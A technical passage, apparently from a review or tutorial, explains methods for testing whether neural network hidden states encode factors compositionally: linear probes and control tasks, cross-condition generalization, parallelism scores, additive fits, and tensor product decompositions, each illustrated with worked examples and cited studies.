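None of this implies that the units of a cluster are close together. A programmer can renumber the units of an ordinary network, along with their connections, without changing anything it does, so a unit's position has no meaning. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, gave it one by placing 400 units on a 20-by-20 grid and adding a connection cost to the training objective:

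λ (sum of all absolute weights and offsets + A × sum of |W_ij| D_ij)

W_ij is the recurrent weight between units i and j, and D_ij is the distance between them. Training also swapped units' positions when this lowered the cost.

After training on the 20 tasks of Yang and colleagues, about 100 units remained important, and those with similar task variances tended to be neighbours. Liu and colleagues counted isolated units, which had no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours, and compared this count with the counts from 10,000 random rearrangements of the important units. Networks with the distance penalty had significantly fewer isolated units than the rearrangements. Networks with only a general weight penalty, or no penalty, did not differ from chance. Results were similar for a harder set of 84 tasks.

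## Probing for a factor

A linear probe can find factors that are spread over many units or have too little variance to appear in a PCA plot. But a probe can be accurate even when the code has no compositional structure, so its accuracy is weak evidence of such structure without the right comparison.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the simulated robot network of Eisermann and colleagues encodes the direction of a push. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on a few thousand trials, and saves the hidden state h at the end of each movement with a label y, "left" or "right". A random fifth of the trials becomes the test set. On the rest, the researcher fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the units into a probability:

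p(left | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w and the offset b are the values that minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖w‖²

The first term shrinks as the probe gives the correct labels more probability. The second is a regularization penalty that discourages large weights, which often come from fitting noise. The researcher tries several values of λ on part of the training data and keeps the best one. With four actions, the probe has four weight vectors and picks the action with the highest score.

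The probe's accuracy should then be compared with chance. Guessing among four equally common actions gives 25%, but if one action makes up 60% of the trials, always naming that action gives 60%. With 200 test trials, the accuracy of guessing at 25% has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a score of 28% is no evidence that the hidden states encode the action. If the researcher saves several hidden states per trial, all of them should go in either the training set or the test set, because successive states are often nearly identical and the probe could otherwise score well by recognising the trial.

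### Two hypotheses about arithmetic

In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) used probes to compare two explanations of how a recurrent network does arithmetic. Their 20 GRUs each had only 15 hidden units. Each GRU read expressions such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))" one word or bracket at a time and then had to give the answer. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most of the GRUs also handled expressions of other lengths, up to nine numbers, although their errors grew with length.

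A network could solve such an expression recursively, by working out the value inside the current brackets and storing the unfinished outer parts. Or it could work cumulatively, by keeping a running total and a "mode" that determines whether to add or subtract the next number. After the word "three" in the example, the recursive strategy requires the value −1 (2 − 3), while the cumulative strategy requires 6 (5 − 2 + 3).

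The researchers calculated both sequences of values for each expression and trained linear probes to predict them from the hidden states of the best GRU. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive values. A probe for the mode was 98% to 100% accurate for expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate for those with nine.

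This is better evidence than a single high accuracy would be, because both probes used the same hidden states and had the same number of weights. However, the cumulative explanation fitted poorly for expressions in which all the brackets close at the end, which should be the easy case because the network never has to return to an earlier mode. The predicted total also changed a little at every step, while the true running total often stays constant and then jumps. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the network integrates information more gradually than their hypothesis assumed. This gradual change happens within one expression, so it is different from gradual emergence.

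### 216 points in 256 dimensions

The arithmetic probes had 15 weights and an offset to fit thousands of different hidden states, so they could not match arbitrary targets. A probe on the robot network would have much more freedom to do so, because that network has 256 units and the full design has only 216 combinations of 4 actions, 6 colours and 9 objects.

Let h₁ to h₂₁₆ be the mean hidden states of the combinations, and give each combination a label y of +1 or −1 in any way at all. A probe fits these labels exactly if

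w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i from 1 to 216

These are 216 equations with 257 unknowns. If the means are in general position, meaning none is a weighted average of the others (with weights that sum to 1 but may be negative), the equations have a solution for every choice of labels. A linear probe can therefore fit any of the 2²¹⁶ (about 10⁶⁵) possible labelings, including one that separates "pick up" from "put down" and one that separates 108 randomly chosen combinations from the rest.

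Testing on new trials does not reveal that the labels are meaningless. Suppose the means are random, with a variance of 1 in each unit, and single trials scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.2. The smallest weight vector that fits a random labelling has a length of about 2.35. The probe's output for each combination then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × 2.35 = 0.47, and it has the wrong sign on only about 2% of new trials. The new trials come from the same combinations and so keep the same random labels, whereas in the earlier LDA example each trial had its own random label, and new trials did reveal the problem.

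In an additive code, the 216 means vary along at most 3 + 5 + 8 = 16 directions, so a linear probe has only 17 numbers to adjust, including the offset. By Cover's counting theorem, it can fit at most about one in 10⁴¹ of the possible labellings. The real action labels can be among those it can fit, so a probe for action may score close to 100% in both codes. High accuracy on familiar combinations therefore does not show that a code is compositional.

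### Controls

Probing an untrained network shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers, for the part of speech of each word. A linear probe on the second layer was 96.6% accurate, compared with 96.3% for an untrained LSTM on top of the same word vectors. By this measure, training the LSTM layers added only 0.3 percentage points.

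Hewitt and Liang also introduced control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words. It could do the same with real tags. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" a verb without using its role in the sentence. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The results for ELMo's first layer were:

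| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units could also learn most of the random tags. Selectivity was higher for the second layer of the trained ELMo network (31.4) than for the untrained LSTM (20.6), so probes on the trained layer probably relied less on recognising individual words.

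For the robot network, the result would depend on how the researcher assigns the random labels. Suppose the 216 means are unrelated but well separated. If every trial gets its own random action label, the control probe scores 25% and the real one nearly 100%, so selectivity is about 75 points even though the code has no structure. If every combination gets a random label instead, both probes score nearly 100% and selectivity is close to zero. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity to mean the representation genuinely encodes the property. This example shows that high selectivity rules out only the shortcut that the control task was designed to imitate.

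*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To test for this shortcut, one control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

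Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that was 94.28% accurate on parts of speech and 74.48% accurate on random tags. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had indicated that it was the most selective. The paper attributes this to control tasks' assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags, when a representation may also contain the identity of each word, which makes the random tags easier to learn.

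Description-length probes measure how hard the labels are to learn as well as how accurately the probe predicts them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the hidden states and labels and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels at full cost, log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost is

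L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_i(labels in the next block | hidden states)

where p_i is the probability from the probe trained after step i. With four actions, a label costs 2 bits without a probe, and 0.15 bits once the probe gives the correct action a probability of 0.9. A pattern that the probe can learn from few examples therefore has a short code.

For ELMo's first layer, the probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones, with code lengths of 96 and 515 kilobits. For the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags, by 96.3% to 93.7%, but the random tags needed 302 kilobits and the real tags only 173. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. Code length also made the difference between trained and untrained networks clearer. In a separate part-of-speech experiment, accuracy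 was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, and the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Researchers still use these probes, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

In the robot task, an additive code would do better on this measure than 216 unrelated means, because the probe can learn the actions from far fewer combinations. With unrelated means, the probe must be trained on a combination before it can label it reliably, and covering all 216 takes about 1,300 trials on average if combinations are drawn at random.

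Correlated factors can also make a probe misleading. In the smallest training set of Eisermann and colleagues, the arm pushed each object in only one direction, so a probe for direction could score perfectly just by identifying the object. The researcher needs trials in which each object moves in both directions equally often. If the data are fixed, scoring the probe separately for each object at least reveals the problem, since a probe that identifies only the object does no better than chance on the trials with that object.

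### Splitting by combination

A more direct test holds out whole combinations. For example, the researcher can train a probe for left and right on eight of the nine objects, test it on the ninth, and repeat for each object. The average accuracy is the cross-condition generalization. If the 216 means are unrelated, nothing the probe learns from eight objects applies to the ninth, and the expected accuracy is 50%.

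Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) defined this measure for brain recordings in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, although they cite earlier studies that used similar techniques, often for one variable at a time. They call a variable "abstract" if a linear decoder (another name for a probe) generalizes to conditions outside its training set. They compare cross-condition generalization with shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of a decoder over all the ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups.

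They illustrate the difference with four conditions, made up of two contexts, each with and without reward. These conditions can be divided into pairs in three ways: by context, by reward, or by a mixed rule that groups each condition with the one that differs in both.

| Arrangement of the four means | Cross-condition generalization | Divisions a linear decoder can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | Chance | All three |
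| Two clusters, one for each context | High for context only | Context |
| Square | High for context and reward | Context and reward |
| Distorted square | High for context and reward | All three |

The last row shows that a probe can succeed with arbitrary labels even when the hidden states have compositional structure. A moderate distortion lets the probe learn the mixed rule, but the directions for context and reward stay similar enough for probes of those two factors to transfer.

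In the experiment, monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. This gave eight conditions in two contexts, and nothing visible in a single trial indicated the context. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys performed above chance on the rest, so they had evidently inferred that the context had changed. Recordings from the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex showed high cross-condition generalization for several variables, including the context, and high shattering dimensionality. Bernardi and colleagues found similar arrangements in simulated multi-layer networks.

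With only a few conditions, a high score can be luck. If the means of four conditions are random points in a high-dimensional space and the noise is low, a decoder trained on two of them classifies the other two perfectly about one time in five. Bernardi and colleagues therefore average the score over all choices of training and test conditions and compare the result with the scores for conditions at random locations.

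A code can have high cross-condition generalization without being exactly additive. In the opening example, moving the last corner of the rectangle from (3, 1) to (2, 2) created an interaction. A probe trained to distinguish the two actions with the first object puts its boundary at 1.5 on the first axis, halfway between (0, 0) and (3, 0). With the second object, the actions are at (0, 1) and (2, 2), which are still on the correct sides of the boundary, so the probe's accuracy is 100% despite the interaction. Detecting the interaction requires comparing the factor directions directly.

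An additive code can also fail the test. Suppose changing the action adds (1, 0) and changing the object adds (3, 1). A probe trained with the first object puts its boundary at 0.5 on the first coordinate. With the second object, the actions are at (3, 1) and (4, 1), so the probe gives both the same label and scores 50%. Training on several objects helps if their differences include the direction that caused the error, because the probe can then become insensitive to that direction. If factor directions are perpendicular, as in the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, changing the object does not shift the actions relative to the boundary.

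It also matters whether the network was trained on the combinations held out from the probe. The monkeys had experienced all eight conditions, and only the decoder had not been trained on some of them. A probe that passes this kind of test shows that the code for familiar combinations has reusable directions, but it does not show what happens with a new combination. The four combinations that Eisermann and colleagues withheld from their network would allow a stricter test. A probe for the direction of the push, trained on familiar combinations, could show whether the hidden state for a yellow banana pushed left contained that direction even when the network's sentence was wrong.

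### Separable objects, shared units

Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects*, tested whether networks trained on videos of moving objects learn to separate the objects without labels. Some of their models had "slots", which are separate parts of the representation for different objects. Others had a single shared representation z, which a non-recurrent image encoder computed from each video frame.

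To test how well a model separated the objects, the researchers made pairs of frames in which only one object changed. They trained a linear classifier to name that object from the absolute change in each unit,

|Δ| = |z(first frame) − z(second frame)|

A model can score perfectly even if the objects share units. Suppose a change to the first object moves unit 1 a little and unit 2 a lot, while a change to the second object does the reverse. Both units respond to both objects, but a linear classifier can tell the two patterns apart.

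Models without slots that learned to predict the next state scored close to 100% on the two simplest datasets when trained on the most data, and around 70% on the harder ones. Untrained networks scored only slightly above chance, as did a model trained with a similar method on single frames, without predicting the next state. Separability mostly increased with the amount of training data, but this result, like the one in the 2021 robot study, compares separately trained networks.

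The shared units also contained information about the type of change. Saanum and colleagues compared 300 changes by the cosine similarity of their |Δ| vectors. In the models without slots, changes to the same object had similar vectors, and so did changes of the same type, such as moves in the same direction, even by different objects. Changes of the same type were much less similar in the models with slots. The models without slots often predicted later states as well as the models with slots, or better. The researchers suggest that overlapping codes help a network apply what it learns about one object to another.

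The classifier's test set contained new pairs of frames, so its accuracy does not measure cross-condition generalization. A stricter test could involve training the classifier on movements and testing it on rotations. The similarity between changes of the same type suggests some reuse across objects, but Saanum and colleagues did not test whether a probe for the type of change transfers to a new object.

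### When a probe succeeds and the model does not

A network can fail a task even when a probe can read the answer from its hidden states. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared probe results with the models' own answers for 12 language models from four families. One task was to decide whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested. Another task was to decide whether the adjective still applies when the noun is replaced with a broader one. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.

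The quality of the models' answers varied widely. On the first test, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model had a weighted F1 score of 77.97, and its instruction-tuned version scored 18.01. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it is weighted by how common each label is. Linear probes on the hidden states did consistently better than a random baseline in all the model families, and usually did best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but do not reliably express it in their answers.

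The scores suggest a less favourable reading of both results. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on the first test, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer if that answer were correct about 85% of the time. Five models scored exactly 33.33 on the second test, the score for always giving the same answer when the two labels are equally common. Some of the higher scores on the first test may therefore reflect no reasoning about adjectives. If one label is that common on the first test, the random baseline for the probes is also too low there, because a probe could beat it by always choosing that label.

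The comparison also favours the probes, which learned from thousands of labelled examples of the task, while the models had to answer from a prompt. A probe may combine information that the model never combines itself. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the models use the information the probes detect, and they recommend interventions to find out.

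## Measuring whether factors add up

To find out whether factors add up, a researcher has to compare the mean hidden states directly. Probe transfer is not a reliable test, because a probe can transfer to new combinations even when the factors interact, and it can fail to transfer even when the code is a perfect sum.

### Fitting the additive model

The researcher first averages the hidden states of all trials with the same combination, taking them from the same moment in each trial. For the simulated robot task this gives 216 mean vectors. The additive model approximates the mean h̄ for action a, object o and colour c by m + u_a + v_o + w_c, and the best vectors are those that minimise

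Σ ‖h̄_aoc − (m + u_a + v_o + w_c)‖²

When every combination is present and counts equally, the solution consists of simple averages. The baseline m is the average of all 216 means, and u_a is the average of the 54 means with action a, minus m. The object and colour vectors follow in the same way. If e_aoc is the part left over, the factors explain this share of the variance:

R² = 1 − Σ‖e_aoc‖² / Σ‖h̄_aoc − m‖²

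In the version of the opening example with a displaced corner, the four means were (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). Their average is (1.25, 0.75). The action shifts the mean by ±(1.25, 0.25) and the object by ±(−0.25, 0.75), which leaves an interaction of ±(−0.25, 0.25) at each corner. The squared lengths of these vectors are 1.625, 0.625 and 0.125. So the action explains 68.4% of the variance, the object 26.3% and the interaction 5.3%.

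An R² of 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because four points can differ from their average in only three independent ways, and the two factors cover two of them. Four unrelated random means would score 67% on average. With 216 combinations, the factors cover only 16 of 215 ways, so unrelated means would score about 7%. Adding a vector for every pair of factor values, such as "push left" with "banana", raises the coverage to 95 of 215 ways and the average score for unrelated means to 44%. Factors and pairs that together explain half of the variance therefore do only slightly better than they would on unrelated means.

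Predicting combinations left out of the fit is a stricter test. In the small example, the prediction for the fourth corner from the first three is (3, 1), which is 1.41 away from the true mean at (2, 2). The error in the full fit was 0.35 at each corner. The prediction is also closer to (3, 0), the mean for the second action with the first object, than to the true mean. In the robot task, a researcher could leave out each combination in turn and count how often the prediction is closer to the correct mean than to any of the other 215.

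Noise in the means also inflates the measured interaction. If a network has 256 units, single trials vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each unit, and the researcher averages 10 trials per combination, noise displaces each mean by a squared distance of about 256 × 0.2² / 10 = 1.02. The additive model has 17 free vectors for 216 means, so it absorbs only 8% of this noise, and the rest is counted as interaction. To correct for this, the researcher can split the trials for each combination into two halves, estimate the interaction in each half, and average the dot products of the two estimates. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so its contribution to the dot products averages to zero.

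### The parallelism score

Bernardi and colleagues, who defined cross-condition generalization, also introduced a measure of whether a factor has the same direction everywhere, as the review *Neural population geometry* (2021) notes. For a factor with two values, the researcher takes the difference between its two mean states in every setting s of the other factors. The parallelism score is the average cosine between these difference vectors:

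PS = average over all pairs s, s′ of (d_s · d_s′) / (‖d_s‖ ‖d_s′‖)

In the example with the displaced corner, changing the action adds (3, 0) with the first object and (2, 1) with the second. The cosine between these difference vectors is 6 / (3 × 2.24) = 0.89. If changing the action adds (2, −1) with a third object, the three pairs of vectors have cosines of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.60. The parallelism score is their average, 0.80. The four actions of the robot task form six pairs, and each pair of actions has 54 difference vectors, one for each combination of object and colour.

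The score uses all dimensions, so it detects interactions that a plot can miss. The four task vectors in the earlier example formed a perfect square on two principal components, but their parallelism score is only 0.28.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) calls the same cosine the abstraction score and reports that, under mild assumptions, this score strongly predicts changes in a probe's error on new combinations. But a score of 1 does not guarantee additivity, because the cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. If the action adds (3, 0) with one object and (1, 0) with another, the score is 1 but the interaction is (−2, 0).

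Noise lowers the score, especially for factors with small shifts. Suppose the 256-unit network has a perfectly additive code in which two actions lie 3 apart and two objects lie 1 apart. With 10 trials per combination, noise adds about 2.05 to the squared length of each difference vector but doesn't change the dot products on average. The score is then about 9/11.05 = 0.81 for the action and 1/3.05 = 0.33 for the object. A researcher might conclude that the network encodes objects less compositionally, although the two factors differ only in the size of their shifts.

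The parallelism scores of arbitrary groupings provide a baseline for judging a factor's score. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) computed parallelism for all 35 ways of dividing eight conditions into two groups of four. In a design with three two-valued factors, only three of those divisions correspond to factors.

Some evidence links parallelism to compositional generalization. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports that models with higher parallelism tended to do better on new combinations in an object-shape task. Training sets in which the attributes carried less information about one another also produced higher parallelism. The training data could therefore have caused both the parallelism and the better generalization, and the paper acknowledges that one relationship may account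 for the other. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) proposes that parallel codes support compositional generalization in people as well.

### A small interaction that the output depends on

R² and the parallelism score both weight an interaction by its size, which is a poor guide to whether the network uses the interaction. For example, a network might have to respond only when the action and object match (first with first, or second with second). Suppose the action shifts its hidden state by ±3 along one axis and the object shifts it by ±2 along another. Along a third axis, the value is +0.3 for matching pairs and −0.3 for the others.

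The interaction accounts for 0.09 of a total variance of 13.09, so the additive model explains 99.3%. The parallelism score is 0.98 for the action and 0.96 for the object. Yet no weighted sum of the first two axes can separate matching pairs from the rest, so the output depends on the third axis. If each hidden state is replaced with its additive approximation, the third coordinate becomes 0 and the network does no better than chance.

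Conversely, a large interaction has no effect on behaviour if it lies in directions that the output weights map to zero. For both reasons, it helps to feed the approximation into the rest of the network and check whether the output is still correct. Researchers have done this mainly for sequences, where a plain sum of symbol vectors is not enough because it loses their order.

### Binding symbols to positions

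Smolensky introduced tensor product representations in 1987 as a way to store symbolic structures in vectors. Each symbol has a filler vector f and each position has a role vector r. Their outer product, f ⊗ r, is a table whose entry in row i and column j is f_i × r_j. The code for a sequence is the sum of these outer products, one for each symbol paired with its position.

Take the fillers A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1), and the roles first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1). The two possible orders give different codes:

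| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ first | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B ⊗ second | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **Code for AB** | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| B ⊗ first | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A ⊗ second | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Code for BA** | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

A plain sum would be (4, 3) in both cases. A readout finds the first symbol in AB by taking the dot product of each row with the role vector (1, 1) and dividing by that vector's squared length, 2. This gives ((4 − 2)/2, (3 + 1)/2) = (1, 2), which is A. The same operation with (1, −1) gives (3, 1), which is B.

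The code is distributed because every symbol contributes to all four numbers. It is also compositional because "A in first place" adds the same table no matter which symbol comes second. In the additive model, the factors are "symbol in first place" and "symbol in second place".

To compare such a code with a hidden state, researchers write the table as one long vector and multiply it by a matrix M. For a fixed role r, the result is a linear function of the filler f, written A_r f, with a different matrix A_r for each role. This is the Ax + By scheme from the start.

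### Digit strings and sentences

McCoy and colleagues tested whether their digit-copying GRUs had codes of this form. They built a tensor product decomposition network, which computes

M(flatten(Σᵢ rᵢ ⊗ fᵢ))

and trained its fillers, roles and matrix M to reproduce the GRU's final hidden state for each string. The researchers had to specify which role each digit has. Under left-to-right roles, the 2 in the string 5, 2, 4, 7 is "second". Under right-to-left roles it is "third from last", and under bidirectional roles it is both at once. A role can also consist of the two neighbouring digits. In a bag of words, all digits have the same role, so the code ignores order.

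They then replaced the GRU's encoder with the decomposition network and left the decoder unchanged. The accuracy of this hybrid is the substitution accuracy. The researchers generated 50,000 strings of one to six digits, used 40,000 to train the networks, and repeated each experiment with five random initialisations. They also trained networks to reverse the digits, sort them, or take them alternately from the two ends:

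| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Alternate | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

A sum of bound digits can therefore replace the recurrent computation with almost no loss. The training task determined which positions mattered. For sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, a bag of words worked nearly as well as any other scheme. Bidirectional roles can reproduce either one-directional scheme, so their high scores alone don't show that a network uses both positions.

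The decoder influenced which role scheme fitted a network more than the encoder did. McCoy and colleagues combined one-directional, bidirectional and tree-shaped encoders with decoders of the same three types. For networks with a tree-shaped decoder, roles based on positions in a tree fitted best, whichever encoder they had. No scheme fitted the networks with a bidirectional decoder well. The network whose encoder and decoder were both bidirectional also copied only 83% of strings correctly, so it may not have learned a reliable code for order.

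Results for real sentences were much weaker. The researchers decomposed the vectors from four existing sentence encoders, two based on LSTMs and two on trees, and divided each error by the error for random vectors. For InferSent, an LSTM encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the error was 0.19 with a bag of words and 0.16 with the best structured roles. The largest improvement was from 0.27 to 0.17, for a tree-based model trained on film reviews.

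To look for weaker structure, McCoy and colleagues used analogies such as "I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know". This equation holds if roles count from the left, because each side reduces to "now" in third place, but it fails if they count from the right. InferSent, Skip-thought (the other LSTM encoder) and one of the tree-based models fitted the analogies for bidirectional roles best, and all four encoders did poorly on the bag-of-words analogies. The researchers conclude that word order had a weak effect, largely masked by the bag-of-words part of the encoding. A good overall fit therefore hid a small component, although the encoders could also have used roles that nobody tested.

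### Roles learned from a network

The decomposition network works only if the researcher guesses the right roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) replaced the guess with a learned component in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. An LSTM reads the input and assigns each word a weighted mixture of up to 50 role vectors, and a training penalty pushes the mixture toward a single role.

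They applied it to SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into a series of actions (here, two left turns and a jump). They analyzed a GRU with 100 hidden units that got 98.47% of test commands entirely right. The learned roles reached a substitution accuracy of 94.83%, while none of the hand-made role schemes exceeded 44.00%.

An analysis that learns its own roles might succeed trivially, for example by giving every command a different role. Soulos and colleagues therefore also trained a version that assigned each word exactly one of the 50 roles, and its accuracy was still 92.44%. They worked out rules by hand that predicted every assigned role in 98.7% of the test sequences. One role occurred only with the word "and". Another marked the last word before "after", which is "twice" or "thrice" if either appears in that part of the command.

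They then edited the hidden states. For "jump opposite left", they subtracted the vector for "opposite" in its role, added the vector for "around" in the same role, and passed the result to the decoder. The output changed to the actions for "jump around left". If the new word changed the roles of other words, they updated those too. The decoder usually gave the expected output even after several replacements in a row. These edits work only if the individual parts do what the analysis predicts, whereas a good approximation of the whole state could succeed without the right parts.

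The test commands came from SCAN's simple split, which divides commands at random, so they were much like those in training. The results show that the network encodes such commands compositionally, but not how it would encode a word in a kind of phrase where that word had never appeared. The researchers also applied the method to the four sentence encoders and again found no evidence of compositional structure.

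### Larger networks

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) extended the method, now called DISCOVER, to other architectures and to large language models. They first trained feedforward networks, GRUs and two kinds of transformer to copy, reverse or alternate strings of letters. Bidirectional roles gave an average substitution accuracy above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and task, and 0.973 in the other. Neighbour roles did worse in every case, although there were 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional roles, so the number of adjustable vectors doesn't explain the good fits.

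The researchers next studied seven open-weight language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They took each model's vector for the full stop after a sentence and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. Using vectors from the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the decoder exactly reconstructed 71% of grammatically varied sentences. It reconstructed 96% when given the tensor product approximation instead.

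McCoy and colleagues argue that the model has an imperfect symbolic structure and that the approximation is a cleaner version of it. The decoder learned from the model's own vectors, so it must have picked up the structure there. But the approximation starts from the words and positions of the actual sentence, so it can restore details that the model has lost. So the decoder's higher score on the approximation does not mean that the model's own vectors contain all the information it used.

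A separate decoder also cannot show that the language model itself uses the structure. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input with approximations in all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, then let the model produce its own answers to six tasks in arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar. The best roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective of the object", and each word's vector also had to include the words before it. With these approximations, average accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy.

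Edits worked here too, with an average accuracy of 0.903 over 31 types. In the expression −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 inside the vectors changed the answer from −14 to −34. Accuracy for this type of edit was 0.978. Edits could also keep a word but change its role, and moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject succeeded in 98% of cases. Editing only the vectors at the word's own position was nearly as effective for changing a word but much less effective for changing a role, so information about structure was spread over several positions.

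A good fit could come from a separate, unrelated vector for every pair of symbol and position. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the approximation, for instance by leaving out every string with C in third place. If a code has no systematic binding, the best strategy for n unfamiliar pairs is to put the leftover symbols in random order, which is right with probability 1/n!, or 17% for three pairs. Nearly all the approximations beat this rate when more pairs were withheld. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and the standard transformer on the alternating task.

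The withheld pairs were new to the analysis but not to the target networks, so this test, like the one on the monkeys' recordings, does not show how a network handles a combination that is new to it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional codes only for the combinations they encounter, which would explain why behavioural studies so often find poor compositional generalization.

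### Codes that score badly and still generalize

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, put these methods into a general form. The researcher specifies how each input x breaks down into parts, a rule ∗ for combining vectors, and a distance δ. An optimiser then finds the vectors for the parts that make the combined vectors f̂(x) as close as possible to the network's real ones, f(x). The tree reconstruction error is the distance that remains:

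TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(x), f̂(x))

If ∗ is addition and δ is squared distance, this is the error left by an additive fit without a separate baseline. The rule has to be restricted in advance. Andreas shows that otherwise, if every input has its own breakdown into parts, some rule always gives zero error, because it can list the right answer for each combination. Even a code that only keeps all combinations distinct would then count as perfectly compositional.

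The error also needs a scale, so *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides it by the error for randomly assigned attributes. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) uses a version of the measure for phrases in language models. This version takes the vectors for the parts from the model and fits only the rule for combining them.

Andreas used the measure to ask whether generalization requires a compositional code. He trained 100 pairs of recurrent networks in which a speaker described two objects with a short string of characters and a listener had to identify them. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training. Codes with a lower reconstruction error had a smaller gap between training and test performance (r = 0.50), but they also tended to perform worse overall (r = 0.57 between error and reward). Some had a low error because the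 speaker sent the same message every time, which is easy to reconstruct but doesn't help the listener identify the objects. Two codes with different errors (4.30 and 2.96) had similar test rewards (0.61 and 0.59).

Andreas concluded that a low error is not necessary for good generalization. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, disputes the common inference that such codes are not compositional. Natural languages are compositional although they have synonyms, words with several meanings, flexible word order, and forms such as "went" that merge two meanings. Conklin measured these four kinds of variation in codes from a similar game, at the point in training where each code generalized best:

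| Code | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | Average variation | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly regular (constructed) | – | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Small networks | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Medium networks | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Large networks | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Random (constructed) | – | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Topographic similarity is the correlation between how different two meanings are and how different their messages are. By this measure, the large networks' codes look closer to random than to regular, but they generalized better than the small networks' codes. Part of the dispute is about the definition of compositionality, since Conklin counts any code that generalizes as compositional.

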